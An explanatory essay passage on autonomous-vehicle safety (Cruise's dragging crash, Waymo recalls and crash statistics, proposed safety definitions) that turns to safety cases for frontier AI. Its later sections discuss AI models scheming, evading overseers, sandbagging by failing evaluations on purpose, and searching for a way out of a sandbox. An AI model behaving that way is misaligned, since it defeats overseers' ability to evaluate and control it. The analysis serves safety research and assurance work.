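Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that the automated driving system (ADS) had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact, which is usually the right response. Koopman and Widen write that the car had lost track of the woman and that Cruise tried to present the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. They think more defensive driving might have avoided the first contact, but they consider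 the second movement the clearer failure because the car moved off without first locating the person it had just struck. In the terms of ISO 21448, misreading the impact was a performance insufficiency, and the lack of a rule to locate the pedestrian before moving was an insufficiency of specification.

Cruise staff met officials the next day and played them a video of the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the staff had intended the video to show the dragging and did not mention it themselves. Poor internet connections had probably kept some of the officials from seeing that part. Cruise showed journalists a version that ended before the car pulled over, and its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) left out the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards the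 authorities, and did not find a deliberate plan to deceive regulators.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later and in November recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they responded after a collision. Its chief executive resigned that month, and in December it dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

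A software change addressed the dragging within weeks, but the company never recovered from how it had reported the incident. UL 4600 and the regulations that followed it depend on monitoring after release, but most of the information about a driverless car's crash comes from the company that operates the car.

### Stopping in front of a fire engine

The Cruise crash involved an injury, which any definition of harm covers, but San Francisco's emergency services complained about robotaxis interfering with their work. Koopman and Widen report that the services had recorded at least 55 such incidents by August 2023, and that the fire department later put the number at 74. Robotaxis had driven through emergency scenes, in one case dragging downed power lines and yellow barrier tape along the street. Others had stopped where a fire engine needed to pass. One drove into a junction on a green light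 and collided with a fire truck that was crossing on red with its siren and lights on, injuring the robotaxi's passenger.

Nobody definitively showed that any of the obstructions had harmed a person. The count also lacks a comparison with human drivers, who block fire engines too. Even so, it shows a gap in the definitions. A car that stops because its software cannot handle a situation is working as designed, and by its design criteria it has reached a minimal risk condition. If the stop delays an ambulance, it may harm someone a mile away. ISO 26262 would not count this as a hazard because nothing malfunctioned. UL 4600's broader idea of loss could include it, but only if the developer traced the effects of a stopped car that far.

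Many cars can also stop this way at once. In August 2023 a line of Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district, and the company blamed a mobile network overloaded by a concert elsewhere in the city. A human driver can keep driving without a phone signal. Koopman and Widen ask what a whole fleet would do after an earthquake.

Eleven of the 74 incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. It is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, which may explain much of the concentration, but its residents still bear more of the risk than people elsewhere.

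### School buses and closed lanes

After Cruise closed, Waymo was by far the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States. Its most persistent problems involved traffic rules that human drivers learn early. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses stopped for children. Waymo updated its software and in December recalled about 3,000 cars, but the district reported more violations after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

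Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides nationwide after cars drove into construction zones. The following month it recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The recall report listed more than a dozen incursions, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

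The problem also recurred. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a recall notice that lists at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, the day Waymo issued another software update. The California DMV dates a three-car incursion on Route 101 near Burlingame to 5 November, but Wilkins places a three-car incursion a few days after the update. If these were separate events, the second is direct evidence that the update did not work; if they were the same event, one of the dates is wrong and the update remains untested.

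On 6 November a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it. Five days later the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets as well, though it continued testing there with specialists at the wheel. To return to the state's freeways, Waymo has to satisfy the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the DMV has set no timetable.

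Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The company called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said the recent ones had caused no collisions or injuries. But the DMV had already judged one round of Waymo's corrections inadequate, and cars that enter closed lanes endanger road crews even if they haven't hit anyone.

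### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its count includes every crash in which another vehicle or person touched a moving Waymo, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
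|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The column of expected crashes depends on how Waymo constructs its human benchmark. It starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, since a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average and each of Waymo's crashes counts once for its own car. It then weights the crash rate *r*ᵢ of each small area by *w*ᵢ, the share of Waymo's miles driven there, because dense districts have more crashes. For injuries it also allows for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report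 to the police:

benchmark = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / (1 − 0.32)

This gives a benchmark of 3.77 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Without the correction in the last step, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The benchmark shares the weaknesses of the white paper's average driver. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call one of them a "risk subsidy". A new car with automatic emergency braking might beat the average even if its automated driver were worse than a person driving the same car. The subsidy seems small for Waymo. In a study it did with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven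 cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

Another problem, raised by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), is that robotaxis often drive empty and so have fewer people in them to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag went off fell by the same 82%. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

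The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the narratives of crashes reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo's figure.

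The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%. The two San Francisco figures measure different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable may explain the lower one. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

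The check was not completely independent, since the mileage figures came from Waymo. Other companies did not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading crash narratives by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. Waymo leaves out freeway miles because it has driven too few for a comparison, so the studies and the 82% figure don't cover freeway driving, which is what California suspended.

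### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as that average, and deaths occurred independently, the chance of seeing none would be

e^(−2.96) ≈ 5%

Even a record with no deaths would barely reach the usual standard of statistical confidence, as expected from test-driving calculations made in the 2010s. But in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. A fleet with the national average death rate would have a 21% chance of at most one death over the same distance. The national rate is also only a rough guide, since it includes rural roads and freeways.

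Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. For indirect evidence, its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

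The 95% fall in serious crashes makes a higher death rate unlikely, since serious injuries and deaths share many causes. But that figure is based on about three events, and Koopman and Widen point to a danger that past rates do not capture. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could cause a cluster of severe crashes in one day. The recalls of November 2026 applied to every Waymo car. Frequent updates also weaken the evidence from earlier miles, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua.

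### Safety as a set of constraints

A fleet can therefore have a far better injury record than human drivers and still pass stopped school buses and drive into roadworks. Koopman and Widen had argued in 2024 that both facts matter in judging safety. They proposed redefining safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low total risk is only one. They also identified four gaps in the existing standards, each involving something that a human driver used to do and that the definitions took for granted.

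The first is that roads are an open world. Under ISO 21448, a company is expected to find enough of the dangerous scenarios before release, but that may be impossible if most of the risk comes from many rare ones. Suppose that 100,000 different hazards each arise once in a billion miles. A car would meet one of them about every 10,000 miles, and fixing any one would prevent only one in 100,000 of those encounters. The company would have to keep finding and correcting hazards for as long as its cars were on the road. UL 4600 fits this need better than ISO 21448 because it requires feedback from the field.

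A driverless car must also keep itself within its operational design domain (ODD). Excluding closed lanes from the ODD is useless if the car cannot tell that a lane is closed. Detecting such changes is especially hard for machine learning systems, which may have no category for what has changed. A network might treat emergency tape as flimsy plastic that poses no collision risk, when the tape is there to keep vehicles out.

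The blocked fire engines are an example of the third gap, unplanned interaction with other systems. A developer cannot analyse every way a stopped car might affect a city, so Koopman and Widen suggest simple rules of behaviour. A robotaxi could leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even when its software estimates a low risk of collision. It could also avoid a street where another robotaxi is stuck.

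The fourth gap concerns law and ethics. Tesla recalled a driver-assistance system that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen imagine a study finding that such rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions and so improve safety overall. They think people would still regard the risk as unreasonable, because the company had programmed its cars to break the law. Similarly, in court, a spotless driving record does not excuse a driver who kills someone by running a red light.

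Their new definitions put these points into the vocabulary of the standards.

| Term | Existing meaning | Proposed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety constraint | Not a core term | A limit that stakeholders require on risk or on other aspects of the system |
| Acceptable | Sufficient for the overall risk set in the safety case (UL 4600) | Meeting every safety constraint, as shown by the safety case |
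| Risk | Probability of harm or loss, combined with its severity | Probability of a loss or a pattern of losses, combined with its importance to stakeholders |
| Loss | Harm to people, animals, property or the environment (UL 4600) | The same, plus damage to the system itself and wider harm to society |
| Safety case | Argument that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment | Argument that safety engineering has ensured the system meets a comprehensive set of constraints |

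The phrase "given environment" was deliberately removed from the definition so that a company can't limit its responsibility for its car to times when the weather and the road are as planned. The preferred wording is also that a system "has acceptable safety" rather than that it is safe.

ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by society's moral concepts, so the old wording could be read to allow all this already. Koopman and Widen argue that a standard should still state what it means, because a company trying to comply cheaply will choose the narrowest reading. A harder problem is that their definitions do not specify who counts as a stakeholder, whether any group with a grievance can add a constraint, or how to choose between constraints that conflict. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* proposes a list that includes defensive driving, obeying road rules,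 following industry standards and not drawing passengers away from safer public transport, but it leaves the thresholds to negotiation. The scheme therefore works better for describing what people object to than for deciding whether a particular car may go on the road.

### Half the deaths, twice as many pedestrians

Koopman and Widen test the idea of net risk with an imaginary system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, about 7,500 of them pedestrians.

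| | Today | With the system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7,500 | 15,000 | +7,500 |
| Everyone else | 32,500 | 5,000 | −27,500 |
| Total | 40,000 | 20,000 | −20,000 |

The system easily passes the test of positive risk balance, but it fails a constraint that a 2020 report for the European Commission had already recommended, against moving risk onto an identifiable group. Pedestrians' share of road deaths would rise from 19% to 75%, and many pedestrians would get no benefit in return.

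The example shows that a total can hide something people reasonably care about, but it is less clear that the system should be banned. Most people both walk and ride in cars. If everyone did the same amount of each, the system would halve each person's risk of death, and it would be odd to refuse it on their behalf. The objection is strongest for those who mainly walk, such as children and people who cannot afford the rides. Banning the system would also mean 20,000 more deaths each year.

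The best argument for a constraint is that in practice there would usually be other options. A company that had to protect pedestrians as well as reduce the total might make its cars slow down on crowded streets and keep most of the benefit. A company judged only on the total would have less reason to look for that solution. But if no such solution existed, more people would die under the constraint, and Koopman and Widen say only that the outcome would be "problematic for some stakeholders".

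In Koopman's later, more dramatic version of the example, deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing near a school, hit by a speeding robotaxi that has run a red light. This version is harder to learn from because it combines lawbreaking, children and an obviously fixable fault. A reader may recoil from any one of these and wrongly conclude that net risk is unimportant.

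Waymo's record differs from both examples. Its cars injure 93% fewer pedestrians than human drivers would, a larger improvement than the overall figure. However, its published categories do not list road workers or children getting off buses separately, and these are the people most exposed to the faults behind its recalls. A small group can face a higher risk without visibly changing a total based on hundreds of millions of miles.

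### The cost of waiting

The argument for judging safety by net harm is that delaying driverless cars also leads to deaths and injuries. In an earlier update, at 170 million miles, Waymo estimated that its fleet was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days while driving more than 4 million miles a week. On that estimate, taking the fleet off the road for three months would mean about 11 more such crashes, provided that people drove the same miles instead. The 2017 RAND study that Waymo cited in 2020 made the same argument on a national scale. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in a statement carried in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

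Koopman does not ask for flawless cars. He accepts that once a system meets all its constraints, nobody should hold it back in the hope of something better. The two sides also agree that an ADS should do less harm in total than people do. Part of what remains between them is factual, and more data could settle it:

- **Deaths:** nobody yet knows whether Waymo's cars cause fewer of them, or whether results from one version of the software hold for the next.
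- **What the rides replace:** at Waymo's injury-crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before they caused more injury crashes than they prevented. A ride that replaces a bus journey may add risk from the first mile.
- **Public reaction:** if people reject the technology after a few shocking crashes, early deployment could delay the benefits that RAND counted. Cruise's collapse is some evidence for this, although its conduct afterwards did at least as much damage as the crash.
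- **The price of a constraint:** teaching a car to stop for school buses may take weeks or years, and only the developer is in a position to know.

A 2018 survey cited by Koopman and Widen found that people might tolerate automated vehicles four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. Waymo's injury figures would meet the lower standard but fall far short of the higher one.

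Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. People who agreed that a system would save 27,500 people and kill 7,500 others could still disagree about whether the lives saved justify the deaths. They could also disagree about whether a death caused by breaking a traffic law is worse than one that was nobody's fault. These are questions of value, and people can use a crash rate to settle them only if they have already decided that only the total matters.

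California's freeway order avoided the hardest form of this choice. The DMV enforced a constraint without waiting for anyone to be hurt, but only on freeways, where Waymo had broken it. The company still provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where the evidence of benefit comes from.

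## AI risks outside the three scopes, and safety cases for general-purpose AI

Waymo's crash rates, the school buses and the closed lanes all concern what a vehicle does on a road. AI researchers of the 2010s also worried about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intend. General-purpose models, which people use for anything from homework to running other software, have made that worry more practical. The table compares the scope statements of the Partnership on AI's charter, the 2019 white paper and UL 4600. "Absent" means that the statement does not mention the subject.

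| Subject | Partnership's charter | White paper | UL 4600, 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Absent | Excluded in words | Included if reasonably foreseeable |
| Security | Included | Included | Details excluded in words, but a security plan is required |
| Ethics | Included | Included only as a source of principles | Excluded in words |
| Acceptable risk | Included as an open question | Included as a goal, the positive risk balance | Society's level excluded in words; the developer sets its own |
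| Human oversight | Included as "human factors" | Included, mainly for handovers to a driver | Effectiveness excluded in words |
| Learning without labels | Absent | Excluded in words | Absent |
| Systems with no fixed domain | Included as a longer-term question | Absent | Absent |
| Misalignment | Included as a longer-term question | Absent | Absent |
| Catastrophic harm | Absent | Absent | Absent |

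The Partnership on AI's charter comes closest to the researchers' worries, with a longer-term question about technology that becomes "more capable across various domains". The charter does not specify who defines what is safe, whereas UL 4600, as Koopman and Widen point out, leaves that definition to whoever writes the safety case.

Wood and colleagues seem to contradict themselves on misuse. Their scope statement excludes it, but they later ask developers to analyse hazards from foreseeable misuse, provided it is not "a deliberate manipulation of the system". On that reading, a developer has to allow for a driver who dozes off with the Highway Pilot on, but not for one who tampers with the attention monitor. Wood and colleagues cover hackers under cybersecurity. UL includes foreseeable abuse as well as misuse.

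The three scopes leave out most cases where someone uses a properly working machine for a harmful purpose. The safety engineers of a driverless taxi can reasonably leave a smuggler who hires it to the police. But this kind of misuse is one of the main dangers of a general-purpose model, because a model that is good at chemistry may also help someone make a weapon.

Two other gaps have grown since 2019. Much of a language model's training uses unlabelled text, so the white paper's exclusion of unsupervised learning now leaves out a technology that carmakers plan to use. UL 4600's exclusion of human supervision made sense for a car with nobody at the wheel. But companies that deploy AI agents often rely on a person to approve their actions, and the standard doesn't help these companies judge whether that person can do the job.

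### Which of the 2016 research problems reached the car standards

The driving documents deal more fully with distributional shift than with the other four problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The operational design domain (ODD) and the white paper's monitoring of incoming data both address it. UL's scope statement covers changes over the vehicle's life, including new types of objects and new behaviour by other road users.

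The ODD has since spread to other fields. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) treats it as a central concept for designing safe AI in areas such as aviation. Experts usually write an ODD by hand early in development, but the paper's method derives one mathematically from data. Software can check an ODD defined this way more easily than a written description, but the derived ODD can only reflect recorded conditions.

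UL 4600 partly addresses the problem of side effects described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). Its broad definition of loss and its long lists cover many side effects, but the problem was about the effects that nobody thinks to list, such as a stopped robotaxi delaying an ambulance.

The car companies largely avoided the problem of safe exploration by training a network on recorded data and then releasing a fixed version, so the car does not experiment in traffic. Prototypes explore in a sense, under a human supervisor, but UL 4600 mostly does not cover those tests.

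Reward hacking and scalable oversight barely appear in the automated driving documents. Wood and colleagues warned that a network's training loss may not reflect safety, which, like reward hacking, is a problem of a badly chosen objective. But a pedestrian detector cannot raise its score by switching off the camera, and a person can easily check whether an image contains a pedestrian. Oversight becomes difficult when a system writes a long program or a scientific argument that its supervisors cannot fully assess.

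### Who changed the meaning of "AI safety"?

Whether these omissions are a fault depends partly on what "AI safety" means. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) lists distributional shift, safe exploration, oversight and threats to human existence among the field's concerns, and calls the field "survival-centric". It suggests that the gravity of such threats helped make "AI safety" a prominent term in international debate.

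*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a tendency among researchers and organisations to define AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems. For people who use the term that way, applying it to a car's error rate makes the term less meaningful. They could reasonably fear that governments will treat a safety standard for automated taxis as progress in reducing the risk of human extinction.

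Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves oppose the narrow usage, and the history supports their position. Engineers had safety standards long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and even the 2016 agenda was about accidents in general. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI. This definition covers work on biased hiring software and bioterrorism as well as driverless cars. The two also reject the idea that the field is a branch of safety engineering.

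They care about the label because a field's boundaries affect who receives funding, whom politicians consult and what researchers read. A definition limited to catastrophes marginalizes people who study bias or privacy. The broad definition avoids this, but the fear of dilution is largely about how much to spend on each harm, and the broad definition doesn't help anyone decide that.

Safety engineers make the opposite accusation, that AI researchers changed the engineers' meaning of "safety". Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes a requirement, which states what a system should do, from a safety requirement, which limits the harm it may cause while doing it. A requirement for an automated driving system (ADS) could be to move into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement could forbid it to cross the lane boundary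 if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s².

Khlaaf considers alignment an ordinary requirement, because it means that the system does what people intended. A developer who calls a model safe because it is aligned has therefore not considered what harm the intended behaviour might do. This criticism is fair, but her argument that alignment should not count as part of safety is harder to accept. A system pursuing a goal nobody wanted can hurt people, and her own definition of safety includes harm from failures to do what was intended.

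*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) extends the accusation to defence. It argues that AI companies have used their altered definition of safety, and society's lack of agreement on how much AI risk to tolerate, to promote systems that depart from established military standards.

Khlaaf also gives a good argument for leaving catastrophic risk out of a car standard, although she was not defending UL 4600. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and there is no standard way to assess a "generic" vehicle. She thinks that requiring a model to first pass an assessment for every conceivable task would go against established practice and achieve little. By the same reasoning, a panel of vehicle and insurance specialists should concentrate on taxis, whose perception software does not threaten civilisation.

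That argument supports the standard only for the products it was meant to cover. Conformance to UL 4600 is not evidence about the safety of AI in general. The argument is also weaker when a carmaker installs a general-purpose model, because such a model has abilities and faults unrelated to driving.

Other authors look to the car standards for methods. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop named UL 4600 among existing efforts to define safety, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, might also be useful for general-purpose AI. People have begun to test whether such methods transfer.

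### From driverless cars to frontier models

UL was early in suggesting that safety cases be used more widely. In August 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was preparing a framework for managing AI risk and asked for advice. UL (2021) recommended safety cases and proposed companion documents, such as a "privacy case" or a "fairness case". A fairness case for hiring software, for example, might claim that the software does not disadvantage older applicants, and support this with an argument and test results. UL also wanted "hard limits" that keep an AI system from doing harm as it nears the edge of its ODD.

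UL told NIST that the right amount of trust in an AI system depends on its use. Doctors need to trust a system that helps with diagnosis to benefit from it. But if the system recommends treatment for a life-threatening condition, some distrust is useful because it leads doctors to seek a second opinion.

That year UL also introduced a mark for AI products in general, the AI Algorithm Reproducibility Process Verification Mark. To get it, a manufacturer has an independent party evaluate the process behind its algorithm. The mark is much narrower than a safety case, since a company may be able to reproduce a harmful algorithm perfectly. In the same letter, UL suggested that NIST consider joining a Partnership on AI project on responsible AI.

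Safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, became a distinct topic in 2024. Early that year, Clymer and colleagues proposed that developers write a structured rationale for why a model is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. In October, Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that both companies and governments could use such documents, and discussed what had to happen before the documents could substantially inform decisions.

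The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research agenda in the same year. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the sketches and templates that the institute's researchers later produced. One was for an "inability" argument, which is meant to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as give serious help with a cyberattack.

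Safety cases for general-purpose AI derive only partly from automated driving. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965. Buhl and colleagues took their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, as UL 4600 does, and mention autonomous vehicles as one precedent among several. Automated driving added the operational design domain (ODD) and practical experience of making safety arguments about neural networks.

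### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim was that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm this way, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
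- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The evidence for the second premise was the model's performance on test tasks that stand in for the real abilities.

Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case with the Assurance 2.0 method. In their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise DeepMind for publishing the argument and the tests, and call the case unusually explicit. But they had to supply several things themselves that an automotive assessor would expect to receive.

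One was a definition of "severe harm". DeepMind had described it elsewhere as harm consequential enough to affect humanity significantly, and had left society to set the exact threshold. The reviewers chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether the case covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards, or whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to deploy.

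The reviewers then applied the factors behind the automotive ASIL rating. Severity was high by definition. Exposure could be high if staff across Google used the model in products such as Search and Android, and controllability was uncertain because the model might evade its overseers. Together, these factors suggested that a high level of rigour was required. The reviewers had no analysis by DeepMind to compare with their own.

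The reviewers challenged the first premise with two disasters that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold, but the CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample. If ordinary controls can miss a harmful change made by accident, a misaligned model might be able to cause a disaster with a single change that looks accidental.

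### A product without a fixed domain

A robotaxi developer would have to name the city where its cars will operate. DeepMind's safety case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The difficulty is greater after public release, when customers decide what to use a model for. Khlaaf believes that the risks of such a model can't be evaluated without a defined operating envelope, and proposes an ODD for AI. It has five basic categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system that can lead to harm, characteristics protected by law or ethics (such as age and disability), and the organisation's assets. An assessor applies the categories to one intended use and rates each hazard by its probability and severity, so a developer offering the model for law, medicine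 and journalism needs three assessments.

Even this is a lot of work. Her lists contain 17 areas of application, eight main roles for people and 19 protected characteristics, which already gives 2,584 combinations. Many will be irrelevant to a particular product, as lightning and livestock are to many robotaxis, but the assessor has to consider the categories before dismissing any, much as a developer does with UL 4600's prompt elements.

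The approach also depends on someone knowing what the system is used for. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) compares general-purpose models with older predictive policing tools. Each of those tools had a limited task, so evidence about it could build up over the years. A police force can start using a general-purpose model without defining or measuring the task, and if it wants to study safety, it has to do original research.

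A model's domain can change even if its developer doesn't change the model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that what counts as frontier AI shifts with the system's tools, permissions and operating environment. For the purposes of a safety case, an assistant that could only read emails becomes a new system when an administrator changes a setting to let it make payments.

Companies can respond by building a boundary. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Researchers first keep the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and OpenAI adds testing and monitoring before wider use. A sandbox is a kind of ODD, so the claims in a safety case for a model inside one can be much narrower than those for a public release. But the boundary has to hold against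 a system that may be good at finding security flaws and may search for a way out, whereas an automated taxi would leave its mapped area only by mistake.

### Risks with no record to measure

Waymo can compare its crashes with those of human drivers because people have been crashing cars for more than a century, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called quantitative risk assessment for general-purpose AI "very nascent", and it was not yet clear how developers would obtain numerical guarantees. According to the report, safety cases would be easier to make for less capable models.

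Multiplying probability by severity works badly for existential catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of such a catastrophe would appear to be infinite, so even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. Counting only people alive today makes the risk finite but doesn't help much. A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths a year. By the rule of three, it would take three million years without a catastrophe to show from experience that the annual chance is no higher than one in a million.

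Feakins and colleagues answer with a principle from British regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company keeps reducing a risk until the cost of the next improvement is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This works for a chemical plant, where the worst accident is terrible but limited. If the worst accident could kill everyone, hardly any cost is disproportionate, including the cost of not releasing the model, so somebody still has to decide which probability of catastrophe is small enough to ignore.

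Many proponents instead limit the safety case to severe harms. Clymer and colleagues defined a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which at least makes the argument's subject definite. Feakins and colleagues object that such a threshold can leave out the same fault when it does less damage. They ask whether a wrongly specified goal is a hazard only when it could cost billions. An engineer following ISO 26262 would record it as a hazard from the start and rate it separately for each situation.

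Inability arguments also avoid the problem of missing statistics, because if a model cannot design a weapon, nobody needs to estimate how often it would. This is probably the best use of safety cases for frontier AI so far, but it won't work for long. DeepMind's reviewers point out that situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers are trying to add an ability that the safety case relies on the model lacking. They recommend that a case specify what observation would make it invalid, which is close to what a safety performance indicator (SPI) does in UL 4600.

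The lack of a record matters less for everyday harms, because companies can count wrong medical answers or unauthorised payments and compare them with the mistakes of human staff. Khlaaf's worked example is an everyday harm, biased output from a language model. She rates it as critical in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, meaning a probability between one in 1,000 and one in ten. The range is wide, and she leaves better methods of estimating likelihood to future research.

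### A system that may recognise the test

A capable language model may be able to tell that it is being evaluated and behave differently for that reason. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many researchers therefore doubt that behaviour alone can provide the necessary guarantees. By contrast, a car tested with a dummy pedestrian does not brake harder because it has recognised the test. The result may still mislead engineers if the dummy looks unlike a real person, but they can fix that with a better dummy.

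DeepMind's reviewers asked of each piece of evidence how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without a dangerous ability fails a test 95% of the time, while a model that has the ability and tries its best fails 10% of the time. Someone who began with even odds and saw the model fail could be about 90% confident that it lacked the ability, because

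0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90

If a capable model would instead fail on purpose, so that it failed 80% of the time, the same result would give a confidence of only 54%. Only the assumption about the model's behavior under test differs, and the test alone cannot establish whether that assumption is correct. Repeating the test would not help much, since a model that hid its ability once would probably do so again.

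DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough situational awareness for such behaviour to matter. That is a reasonable argument for a weaker model, as long as the tests of awareness are hard to fake. Another approach is interpretability, where researchers try to work out which computations produce a model's answers. If they succeed, developers will not have to take those answers at face value.

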